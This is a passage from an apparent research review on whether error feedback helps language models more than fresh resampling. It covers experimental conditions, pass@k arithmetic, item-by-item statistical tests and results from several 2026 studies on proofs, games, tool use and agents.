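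Deleting the attempt did worst because these models always chose their most likely next token, so restoring the transcript to its state before the failure made them write the same action again. With random sampling, deleting the attempt amounts to resampling, which did as well as any other method in İşcan's experiment. Whether a clean restart helps therefore depends heavily on how the model chooses tokens.

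Blocking the exact text was the only reliable way to stop exact repeats, but it didn't produce better actions. In one task, Qwen2.5 0.5B failed to write a file and repeated the faulty call until it ran out of steps. With the block in place, it made the same call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. In the games, the share of illegal moves barely changed, from 81% to 79%.

When Gumaan measured probabilities, the description removed 76% of the average effect in both studies. A bare note that an attempt had failed did about as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the failed text. But in the games, the description made the failed move more likely than the normal record did for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. It was also worse at preventing repeats of mistakes the models already favoured. For moves with a prior probability above 30%, the repeat rate was 60% with the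 description and 38% with the normal record.

The instruction not to repeat a failed action had almost no effect on the measured probabilities, but Qwen2.5 0.5B solved four more of the 24 tool tasks (17 percentage points) when given the instruction. Gumaan offers no firm explanation.

### Removing feedback from larger models

These results don't settle what frontier models do, because Gumaan could not run even a model with 7 billion parameters. In tool use, the larger model in each family had the milder effect, and a line through the six results reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time puts that point between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan rejects it as a forecast. In the games, the larger model in a family did not always have the milder effect, since Qwen2.5 1.5B had a more negative gain than Qwen2.5 0.5B.

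The gain depends on training as well as size. Gumaan followed one model, OLMo 2 1B, through its stages of training. The gain was already negative before any instruction training, at −0.52 nats per token. Training on human or automated preferences between answers brought it to −0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero. Frontier models get much more training after the first stage, and that alone could make them differ from these small models.

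Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat larger models in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*. Their method gives Qwen3 8B or Olmo 3 7B up to 24 attempts at a problem. On most attempts the model sees its previous answer, a verdict and any other feedback, but about one attempt in five starts afresh. To isolate the effect of the feedback, they also ran a version that showed the previous answer and asked the model to check it carefully, but gave no verdict or test results.

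On two sets of programming problems and one set of math problems, the models repeated a wrong answer on the next attempt 62.8% of the time without feedback and 35.9% of the time with it. With feedback, the share of wrong answers they corrected on the next attempt doubled from about 19% to 38%, by a simple average of the published rates. Both versions allowed another attempt, so the feedback itself must have made the difference.

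The effect was smallest in mathematics, where the feedback was only a verdict. Qwen3 8B repeated its wrong answer 65.0% of the time without the verdict and 52.5% with it, which is consistent with models' poor use of bare verdicts in multiple-choice tests. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, the feedback named the failed tests and showed the errors, and the rate of repeated wrong answers fell from 79.2% to 36.5%. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the extra detail caused the larger drop.

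Chen and colleagues also removed the previous answer and kept the feedback, which bears on Gumaan's finding. Repeats fell in five of the six combinations of model and test, including from 51.6% to 12.4% for Qwen3 8B in mathematics. Models of this size therefore also seem more likely to repeat a wrong answer when they see it, even when told it is wrong. In five of the six combinations, models that saw their wrong answer with feedback also repeated it more often than independent samples produced it.

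Yet removing the previous answer lowered the share of problems solved within 24 attempts, by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B and 2.0 for Olmo 3 7B. A failed program can contain a lot of correct code, so a model may gain more from editing it than it loses by copying the mistake. Removing the feedback lowered the share more than removing the answer did for Qwen, but less for Olmo. These differences after 24 attempts are small compared with the effect on the next attempt, probably because the model has many other chances to find a solution.

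In another of their tests, which resembles a placebo control, the researchers took prompts that had led to a correct answer and replaced the feedback with feedback from another attempt, usually at the same problem. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 79.3% for Qwen3 8B and from 78.4% to 76.6% for Olmo 3 7B. The largest drop, 13.7 points, was for Qwen on programming problems, where the feedback described failed tests. In mathematics and science the feedback was only a verdict, so the swap would often have left the message unchanged. The test also favours the real feedback, because it uses only prompts that had already worked with it.

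The evidence on frontier models is less direct. Gumaan cites XiangqiBench, a test in which frontier models play Chinese chess. In one version, rejected moves made up a third of calls in failed games and about a fifteenth in successful ones. Illegal moves therefore remain a problem for some strong models, but this doesn't show that the record of a rejected move causes the next one, since a model that understands the position poorly would also have more moves rejected. The models that looped in the Tower of Hanoi were much larger than Gumaan's, but that experiment had no version without the move history. Measuring the corrective gain takes a few hundred short runs per model, so anyone who can run a large open-weight model could check whether the gain changes sign in that model.

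## How to compare the two regimes fairly

Comparing feedback with a placebo can show whether the content of a message matters, but not whether the feedback loop is worth running. In İşcan's experiment, facts from failed tests did better than the placebo but only as well as fresh attempts. The choice of a fair comparison therefore depends on the question it is meant to answer.

### Four questions and their comparisons

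- How accurate is the model without help? One silent attempt per item answers this.
- Does the model notice its own errors? Ask it to reconsider every answer without a verdict, and compare how often it changes wrong answers and right ones. To test errors that come from outside, plant a false value in some runs, as in *RITE*'s three versions of the same workflow.
- Can the model use feedback? Compare real feedback with a placebo.
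- Does feedback raise success where a checker is available? Compare the feedback loop with resampling under the same checker and at the same cost.

Comparing a feedback loop with a single attempt doesn't show whether the feedback helped, because the loop also gets more attempts. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested a code model with 1.5 billion parameters on MBPP+. The model solved 56.6% of the tasks on the first try and 68.8% after up to eight retries with test results, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. With up to eight fresh attempts and no feedback, it solved 74.9%, which is 6.1 points more than with feedback.

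### Seven conditions

Suppose a test has several hundred puzzles, a checker and a limit of four attempts. The experimenter runs every model on every puzzle under these conditions:

| Condition | What the model gets | What the difference from the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | One answer, no messages | |
| Long attempt | One answer, with the computation of four attempts and an invitation to check | More thinking, including self-checking |
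| Retry without feedback | Four answers in one conversation, with the same neutral request after right and wrong ones; the last answer counts | Committing to an answer and then revising it |
| Resampling | Up to four fresh attempts; the run succeeds if the checker accepts one | Fresh starts, and a checker that picks out a success |
| Verdict | Up to four answers in one conversation; the model learns that each failed answer was wrong | Seeing the failed answer and knowing that it failed |
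| Localised feedback | The verdict, plus where the error is or which rule it broke | The location or the reason |
| Placebo | A true verdict, plus a scrambled message of the same form and length | The link between the message and the actual error |

The comparison should include a long attempt because thinking longer can sometimes replace checking and use fewer tokens. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), which studies when a model should verify its first answer, found no significant difference in accuracy on GSM8K between selective checking and allowing a longer first attempt. The longer attempt used fewer tokens in total.

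Resampling differs from a retry without feedback in two ways, because each attempt starts fresh and a checker picks the winner. The experimenter can separate these effects without another run by scoring the retries twice, once by the last answer and once by whether any of the four was right. The difference between the two scores is the value of having a checker choose. The model sees its earlier answers both when it gets verdicts and when it retries without feedback, so comparing the score with verdicts to the "any of four" score isolates the value of knowing that an answer failed. If the puzzles have only a few possible answers, the experimenter should also compute the score of a guesser who eliminates rejected options.

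Not every study can include the full set. In *DeFAb*, Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026) design a smaller comparison that they haven't yet run. Their tasks give a model a theory and a case that contradicts it. In their illustration, the theory predicts that birds fly, and the contradicting case is a penguin. The model has to write an exception that covers the other penguins without changing what the theory predicts for other birds.

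In both regimes, the model makes one proposal and one revision, with the same limits on calls and output. Only one regime gives the model the checker's report of what its proposal would change. The report covers the contradicting case and the evidence in the prompt, but never the hidden labels that mark which other cases the exception should cover. The model can therefore learn from the checker that its exception failed for the observed penguin, but not the exception's correct scope.

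This design separates the effect of feedback from that of a second attempt, but without a verdict-only condition, it can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the explanation. The sample is also small for its goal. Cooper and colleagues plan to use 128 tasks from 64 related families, and they regard a gain of five points as practically meaningful if its 97.5% interval lies above zero. If the two arms differed on a quarter of the tasks, the interval for a single model would extend about ten points either side of the estimate, so the study would usually miss a real gain of five points.

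### Why resampling needs the same checker

Researchers usually report resampling as *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a given item with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

and the score for the test is the average of this over all items. When the experimenter has recorded *n* attempts at an item, of which *c* succeeded, the usual estimate is

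1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

The average success rate on single attempts doesn't determine pass@*k*, because it also depends on how difficulty varies between items. All four of these models solve 30% of items on a single attempt:

| Chance of solving each item | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|
| 30% on every item | 76% |
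| 37.5% on four fifths of the items, zero on the rest | 68% |
| 60% on half of the items, zero on the rest | 49% |
| 100% on three tenths of the items, zero on the rest | 30% |

In the 8-puzzle, GPT-5-Thinking's score rose from 30% to 68% with up to three retries. The second row shows the same rise without any feedback, so the rise can't be attributed to feedback without a control.

The table also shows how much a checker helps by stopping the run. In the first row, a model that makes four attempts and submits the last one still scores 30%. The checker adds the other 46 points by recognising a right answer and ending the run there. A feedback loop gets the same help, since it stops at the first success. If the comparison group has to pick its own final answer, the experimenter will credit the feedback messages with the gain that came from stopping.

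*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting study, shows how easily this can happen. A set of agents wrote reasoning for a forecast, checked the result, and tried again with feedback if the forecast didn't beat a simple baseline. On solar power data, the share of successful forecasts rose from 39.1% with one loop to 70.4% with three and 88.0% with six. Ahamed and colleagues argue that this steady rise must come from the feedback, because random retries would have made the rate oscillate or level off early.

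But more attempts normally mean more successes, whether or not the feedback is useful. If each attempt were independent and had a 39.1% chance of success, 77% of forecasts would succeed within three attempts and 95% within six. The observed rates are lower, as they would be if some forecasts were harder than others. The feedback may have helped, but this curve can't show whether it did.

### The conditions applied to mathematical proofs

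In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) ran most of these conditions on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They used problems that the models rarely solved and paired each with one of the model's own failed proofs. Under each condition, the model got four independent tries from the same prompt. The table shows how many problems it solved at least once.

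| Added to the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 29 |
| An instruction to produce a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Those and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Those, the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Those, the failed proof and a similar error message from another problem | 27 | 12 |
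| Those and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

When Qwen's prompt included its failed proof, adding the error message raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 40. A message from another problem, matched for type and length, raised it to only 27, so the content of the message mattered. But fresh attempts with a plain instruction solved 45. An experiment that left out the fresh attempts would show a large benefit from feedback, while comparing only those attempts with the full feedback condition would show none.

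The benefit was also narrow, coming mostly from 50 problems whose failed proofs used the syntax of an older version of Lean. On those, the message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. On the other 117, the gain was 4.3 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. DeepSeek-Prover got no clear benefit from the message anywhere.

The models performed worse because they were shown their own failed proofs. When Li and Li replaced each with a failed proof of another theorem, both models recovered most or all of the loss. DeepSeek-Prover copied its own failed proof exactly in 60.8% of samples when it could see that proof, and in 1.6% when it saw the other one.

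In the first two rows, one short instruction tripled Qwen's score. If a feedback prompt contains such an instruction and the baseline doesn't, the instruction can produce the whole difference between them. The effect of combining prompt changes is also hard to predict. Qwen solved 46 problems with the failure notice alone, 45 with the instruction alone and 33 with both. With five versions that put random words before the instruction, it solved between 42 and 49. An experimenter should therefore try several wordings of each condition before attributing a gap of a few problems to the feedback.

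### What to hold equal

All conditions need the same items and starting position. If a feedback run resumes from the last valid board, as in the 8-puzzle, the retries without feedback should resume there too. The rules for undoing a bad move should also match.

Sampling settings can disable a control without the experimenter noticing. When Verma first ran the resampling control at temperature 0, the model returned the same program every time, so the extra attempts added nothing. A token limit that cut off answers in only one condition also created a false difference. Verma corrected both problems before the main runs.

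The two regimes also have to be scored the same way. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) scored the same 2,250 tutoring dialogues with a strict matching rule and with a judge model, and the success rates differed by about 39 points. Ideally, scoring and feedback should use different tests. Otherwise, a model can pass by fitting its answer to the cases quoted in the feedback.

Deciding what to tell the model about the regime itself is harder. A model told that the program will reject bad moves has less reason to check them, while one told that it will get no error messages may check everything twice. If only the instructions for the feedback condition mention error messages, the models may behave differently before the first error.

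One solution is to give the model the same sentence in both conditions, such as "You may or may not receive a message when you make an error." The first attempts are then comparable, and any difference between them is due to chance. But this makes the test less realistic, because people who use a tool usually know whether it reports errors. In a second set of runs, the experimenter could tell the model accurately whether it will receive error messages. Any difference in first attempts between the two sets would then measure how much the expectation of feedback changes how carefully the model works.

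### Equal attempts or equal computation

A model that repairs its work has to reread its earlier attempts and the comments on them. In a longer experiment by Li and Li, with up to 64 attempts at each of 11 problems per model, a repair attempt by Qwen took about 9,100 input tokens on average. A fresh attempt took 115. The result depends on which costs the experimenter matches:

| What both methods had in common | Qwen: repair minus resampling, in points | DeepSeek-Prover: repair minus resampling, in points |
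|---|---|---|
| 64 attempts | −18.3 (−41.8 to +5.3) | −50.7 (−66.4 to −34.5) |
| 200,000 tokens read and written | −25.9 (−50.4 to −2.4) | −73.5 (−89.8 to −53.5) |
| 20,000 tokens written (5,000 for DeepSeek-Prover) | −0.4 (−19.2 to +17.7) | −28.2 (−43.0 to −15.2) |

Repair never came out ahead, but for Qwen the estimate ranges from a tie to 26 points behind. The intervals are wide because there were only 11 problems.

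Matching attempts is reasonable when each one uses something scarcer than computation, such as a laboratory experiment or an hour of a reviewer's time. Matching tokens is fairer when deciding how to spend a computing budget. Tokens that a model reads usually cost less than tokens it writes, so the money spent can fall between the last two rows of the table. An experimenter can record all three quantities during the same runs and plot success against each. If feedback does better on every plot, the conclusion doesn't depend on which quantity is matched.

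Two regimes can use the same number of tokens and still give a model different amounts of help. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each model 20 turns to work on a mathematics problem with a judge, a second model that had the reference solution. On each turn, the model could submit an answer and get a verdict, or ask whether an intermediate claim was true, to which the judge replied "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". For comparison, each model also made between one and eight independent attempts, as many as it took to use about the same number of tokens.

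On 52 hard problems, pass@*k* was roughly 20% to 50% lower than the interactive score. Yue and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling can underestimate what a model can do. Their comparison gives both methods a perfect check on final answers, which many studies omit. But the interactive method also gets help from a judge with access to the solution, and the token count excludes the judge's tokens.

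One published run shows how much that knowledge can contribute. The problem was to count the starting lists of *n* distinct whole numbers that a certain procedure can't reduce to zeros. The solution's central claim is that a list can be reduced exactly when it contains zero or a pair of opposite numbers. After five other questions, the model asked whether this was true, and the judge said yes, so the model never had to prove the claim or risk being wrong about it. It only had to count the lists without a zero or an opposite pair, which is a short calculation.

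Asking the right question took some insight, which is the ability Yue and colleagues want to measure. But a player can also use yes-or-no questions to find an answer without insight. If a judge would say whether the answer was above 500, then whether it was above 250 or 750, and so on, a player who knew no mathematics could find any whole number from 0 to 999 in ten questions.

The token match is also rough. Grok 4.1 Fast used an average of 279 tokens for a whole interactive run, though its successful runs took eight or nine turns, so the count almost certainly excludes reprocessing the conversation on each turn. A budget based on this count allowed only one independent attempt, which the study compared with up to 20 turns of help from the judge. Two further conditions would clarify the result. In one, the judge would give verdicts on final answers but refuse other questions. In the other,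 it would answer intermediate questions with replies taken from a different problem.

### Comparing results item by item

Since every condition uses the same items, the experimenter can compare results item by item. In the Lean experiment, Qwen solved 45 problems with fresh attempts and 40 when given the failed proof and its error message. Feedback led to more successful tries on 21 problems and fewer on 23, so it helped about as often as it hurt. From the totals alone, a reader might conclude that it caused a small loss on a few problems.

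When each item has one result per condition, McNemar's test can compare the conditions item by item. It uses only the items on which exactly one condition succeeds, and tests whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If 30 items are solved only with feedback and 15 only with resampling, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. When there are several attempts per item, the experimenter can draw items at random with replacement, recompute the difference each time, and compute a confidence interval from the results. Each drawn item has to keep all its attempts, because four attempts at one puzzle can't be treated as four independent puzzles.

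These comparisons work only if the files record which result belongs to which item. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the individual results for each condition but didn't link them across conditions. So although it had 5,000 items, it had to rely on the averages of three runs for one of its main comparisons.

A comparison that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that two conditions are equivalent, since a small enough study would find no difference between almost anything. To claim equivalence, the experimenter chooses a margin in advance, such as five points, and checks whether the 90% interval for the difference lies wholly inside it. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, explains how many items this takes. The number depends on *d*, the share of items on which the two conditions disagree, and on the margin *m*:

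*n* = *d* × (1.645 + 1.282)² / *m*²

This gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true difference is zero. (Singh's own formula has 0.842 in place of 1.282. That is the right value for a test against one limit, but with limits on both sides it gives only about a 60% chance.)

If feedback and resampling disagree on a quarter of the items, showing that they are equivalent within a margin of ten points requires about 215 items. A margin of five points requires about 860, and two points about 5,350. Most experiments on feedback have used far fewer items, so they could have confirmed equivalence only within a very wide margin.

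Whether two conditions count as equivalent can depend on the margin chosen. *MisconceptDialogue* compared 15 pairs of conditions, with 530 dialogues in each condition. Three pairs were equivalent within five points, and all 15 were equivalent within ten. One pair differed by 2.1 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to +6.2, so it was equivalent within ten points but not within five.

A fair comparison also depends on whether the claim covers the tested items or new ones. When Qwen saw an error message without its failed proof, it scored 1.73 points higher with the correct message than with one from another problem. For the 167 problems in the study, the 90% interval ran from −0.21 to +3.68, inside the five-point margin that Li and Li had chosen. When they accounted for the chance of drawing different problems, the 95% interval ran from −2.06 to +5.62, which extends past that margin, so the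 result was inconclusive.

### Success by attempt number

A single score after the last attempt can hide a feedback effect that appears early and then fades. The experimenter should plot the share of solved items after each attempt, with all conditions starting from the same first attempts. Verma found that about half of the total improvement came within the first two retries in every condition. With a limit of eight, a method that finds solutions sooner can end with the same score as one that finds them later.

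The success rate on the remaining unsolved items usually falls from one attempt to the next, even under pure resampling, because the easy items drop out first. A falling rate in the feedback condition is therefore not evidence that the model has stopped using the messages. A fair comparison has to measure that rate against the resampling rate at the same attempt number.

Random assignment after a failure tests a single step more directly. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), models proposed numerical methods and a program checked them. The researchers chose at random which failed proposals to offer the model a chance to refine using the diagnosis. The checker accepted 20 of 42 refined proposals (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%). These samples are too small to rule out a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction,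 but the method is easy to copy in a larger test.

### Whether the regime changes the ranking

If one regime raises every model's score by the same amount, the choice of regime matters little for a leaderboard. To test this, the experimenter compares the gap between two models across the regimes. If model A leads by four points in the silent condition and trails by three with feedback, the gap has changed by seven points, and that change needs its own uncertainty interval. A significant effect of feedback on one model but not on another doesn't establish that the effects differ, since they may be almost the same size.

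Close rankings also change by chance. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model and found that drawing a different random sample of calibration text reversed their order in five of eight tests. A sensible precaution is to run the silent condition twice and count how many pairs of models swap places. If more pairs swap between the two regimes, only the excess can count as an effect of the regime.

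There is little direct evidence. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), four models proposed patterns that might explain the two games. With about the same number of tokens, three scored higher on average with full feedback than with independent proposals, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did not. When the comparison group could see its earlier proposals but no results, only Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.2 still did clearly better with feedback. Each average covers three runs, and one of GLM-5.2's comparison runs used 23% fewer tokens than planned, so even this pattern is uncertain.

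Formatting can change a ranking much more than feedback does. Cooper and colleagues gave six models the same 336 tasks in two prompt styles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 in the direct style and all 336 in the structured style, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 273 to 38. All of Sonnet's failures and most of DeepSeek's came from answers that broke the required format. Experimenters should therefore report these format errors separately before concluding that one model uses feedback better than another.

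In the same results, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every task in both styles, so no regime could show a difference between the two models. Before training a model on the new tasks, Cooper and colleagues will therefore measure how many real errors it makes. A comparison of feedback regimes needs the same check for each model.

### Copying real use or isolating an ability

Some researchers want a test to resemble the work that models do. Programmers normally run tests and read the errors, so a score obtained without that feedback describes a rare situation. A silent test is also useless for problems that don't contain enough information to determine the answer. For another part of their benchmark, Yue and colleagues used 46 such puzzles, each a short, strange story with a hidden explanation. Every model scored zero when it couldn't ask questions, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 30.4%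 when it could.

Strict controls can also make feedback look worse than it is in practice. Li and Li showed models their raw failed proofs, whereas many working agents summarise or discard old attempts. Li and Li cite an agent by Requena and colleagues that used frontier models, searched a library of theorems and managed its own history. For that agent, repeated refinement cost less and needed fewer samples than repeated single attempts.

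The reason to isolate an ability is that the score on a realistic test depends on both the model and its checker. When Yue and colleagues had models build web pages from a judge's replies, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 57.2 with one judge setup and 31.3 with another, though the four models they compared kept the same order. Someone choosing between those models could rely on the ranking, but couldn't use the scores to predict performance with a third judge.

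*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a useful middle way by separating the grader's feedback from the environment's. Its agents shop online, use websites, handle customer requests and do simulated housework, and they write lessons for themselves after failed tasks. In the main condition, the agent never sees its grade, its score or the grader's explanation, but it still sees what each action did, how the state changed and any execution errors. An agent in real use would have the same information, since a website reports a broken link but not whether the customer got what they wanted.

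In another condition, the agent also sees the grader's feedback. The published examples show why the two sources should be separate. For one failed customer request, the feedback listed the calls the agent should have made, including the order number, the new address, the replacement item and the payment method. An agent that retried the task with this message could copy the answer.

Zhao and colleagues avoided that problem by testing the lessons on new tasks, where a copied address is useless. The grader's feedback produced a limited improvement on these tasks, and lessons from successful runs helped more. The comparison with successful runs is less controlled, because those runs came from different, easier tasks.

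One of the three systems, SkillOpt, still benefits from a hidden checker. It revises a written set of instructions and keeps a revision only if that revision scores better on a validation set, although the agent never sees the scores. A fully silent version would have to keep or reject revisions without them.

When the original tasks are retried, some will also seem to recover even if the agent has learned nothing. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that the model had failed three times in a row, and some of those failures were bad luck. If the model solves a task 20% of the time, it has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, and it still has a 20% chance of succeeding on the next try. In part of the study, the researchers ran the same tasks without any stored lessons, which controls for this.

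An experimenter who can run only two conditions should copy the real feedback loop as closely as possible and compare it with resampling under the same checker and budget. This comparison helps decide whether to build the loop. Explaining why the loop works or fails also requires the verdict and placebo conditions.
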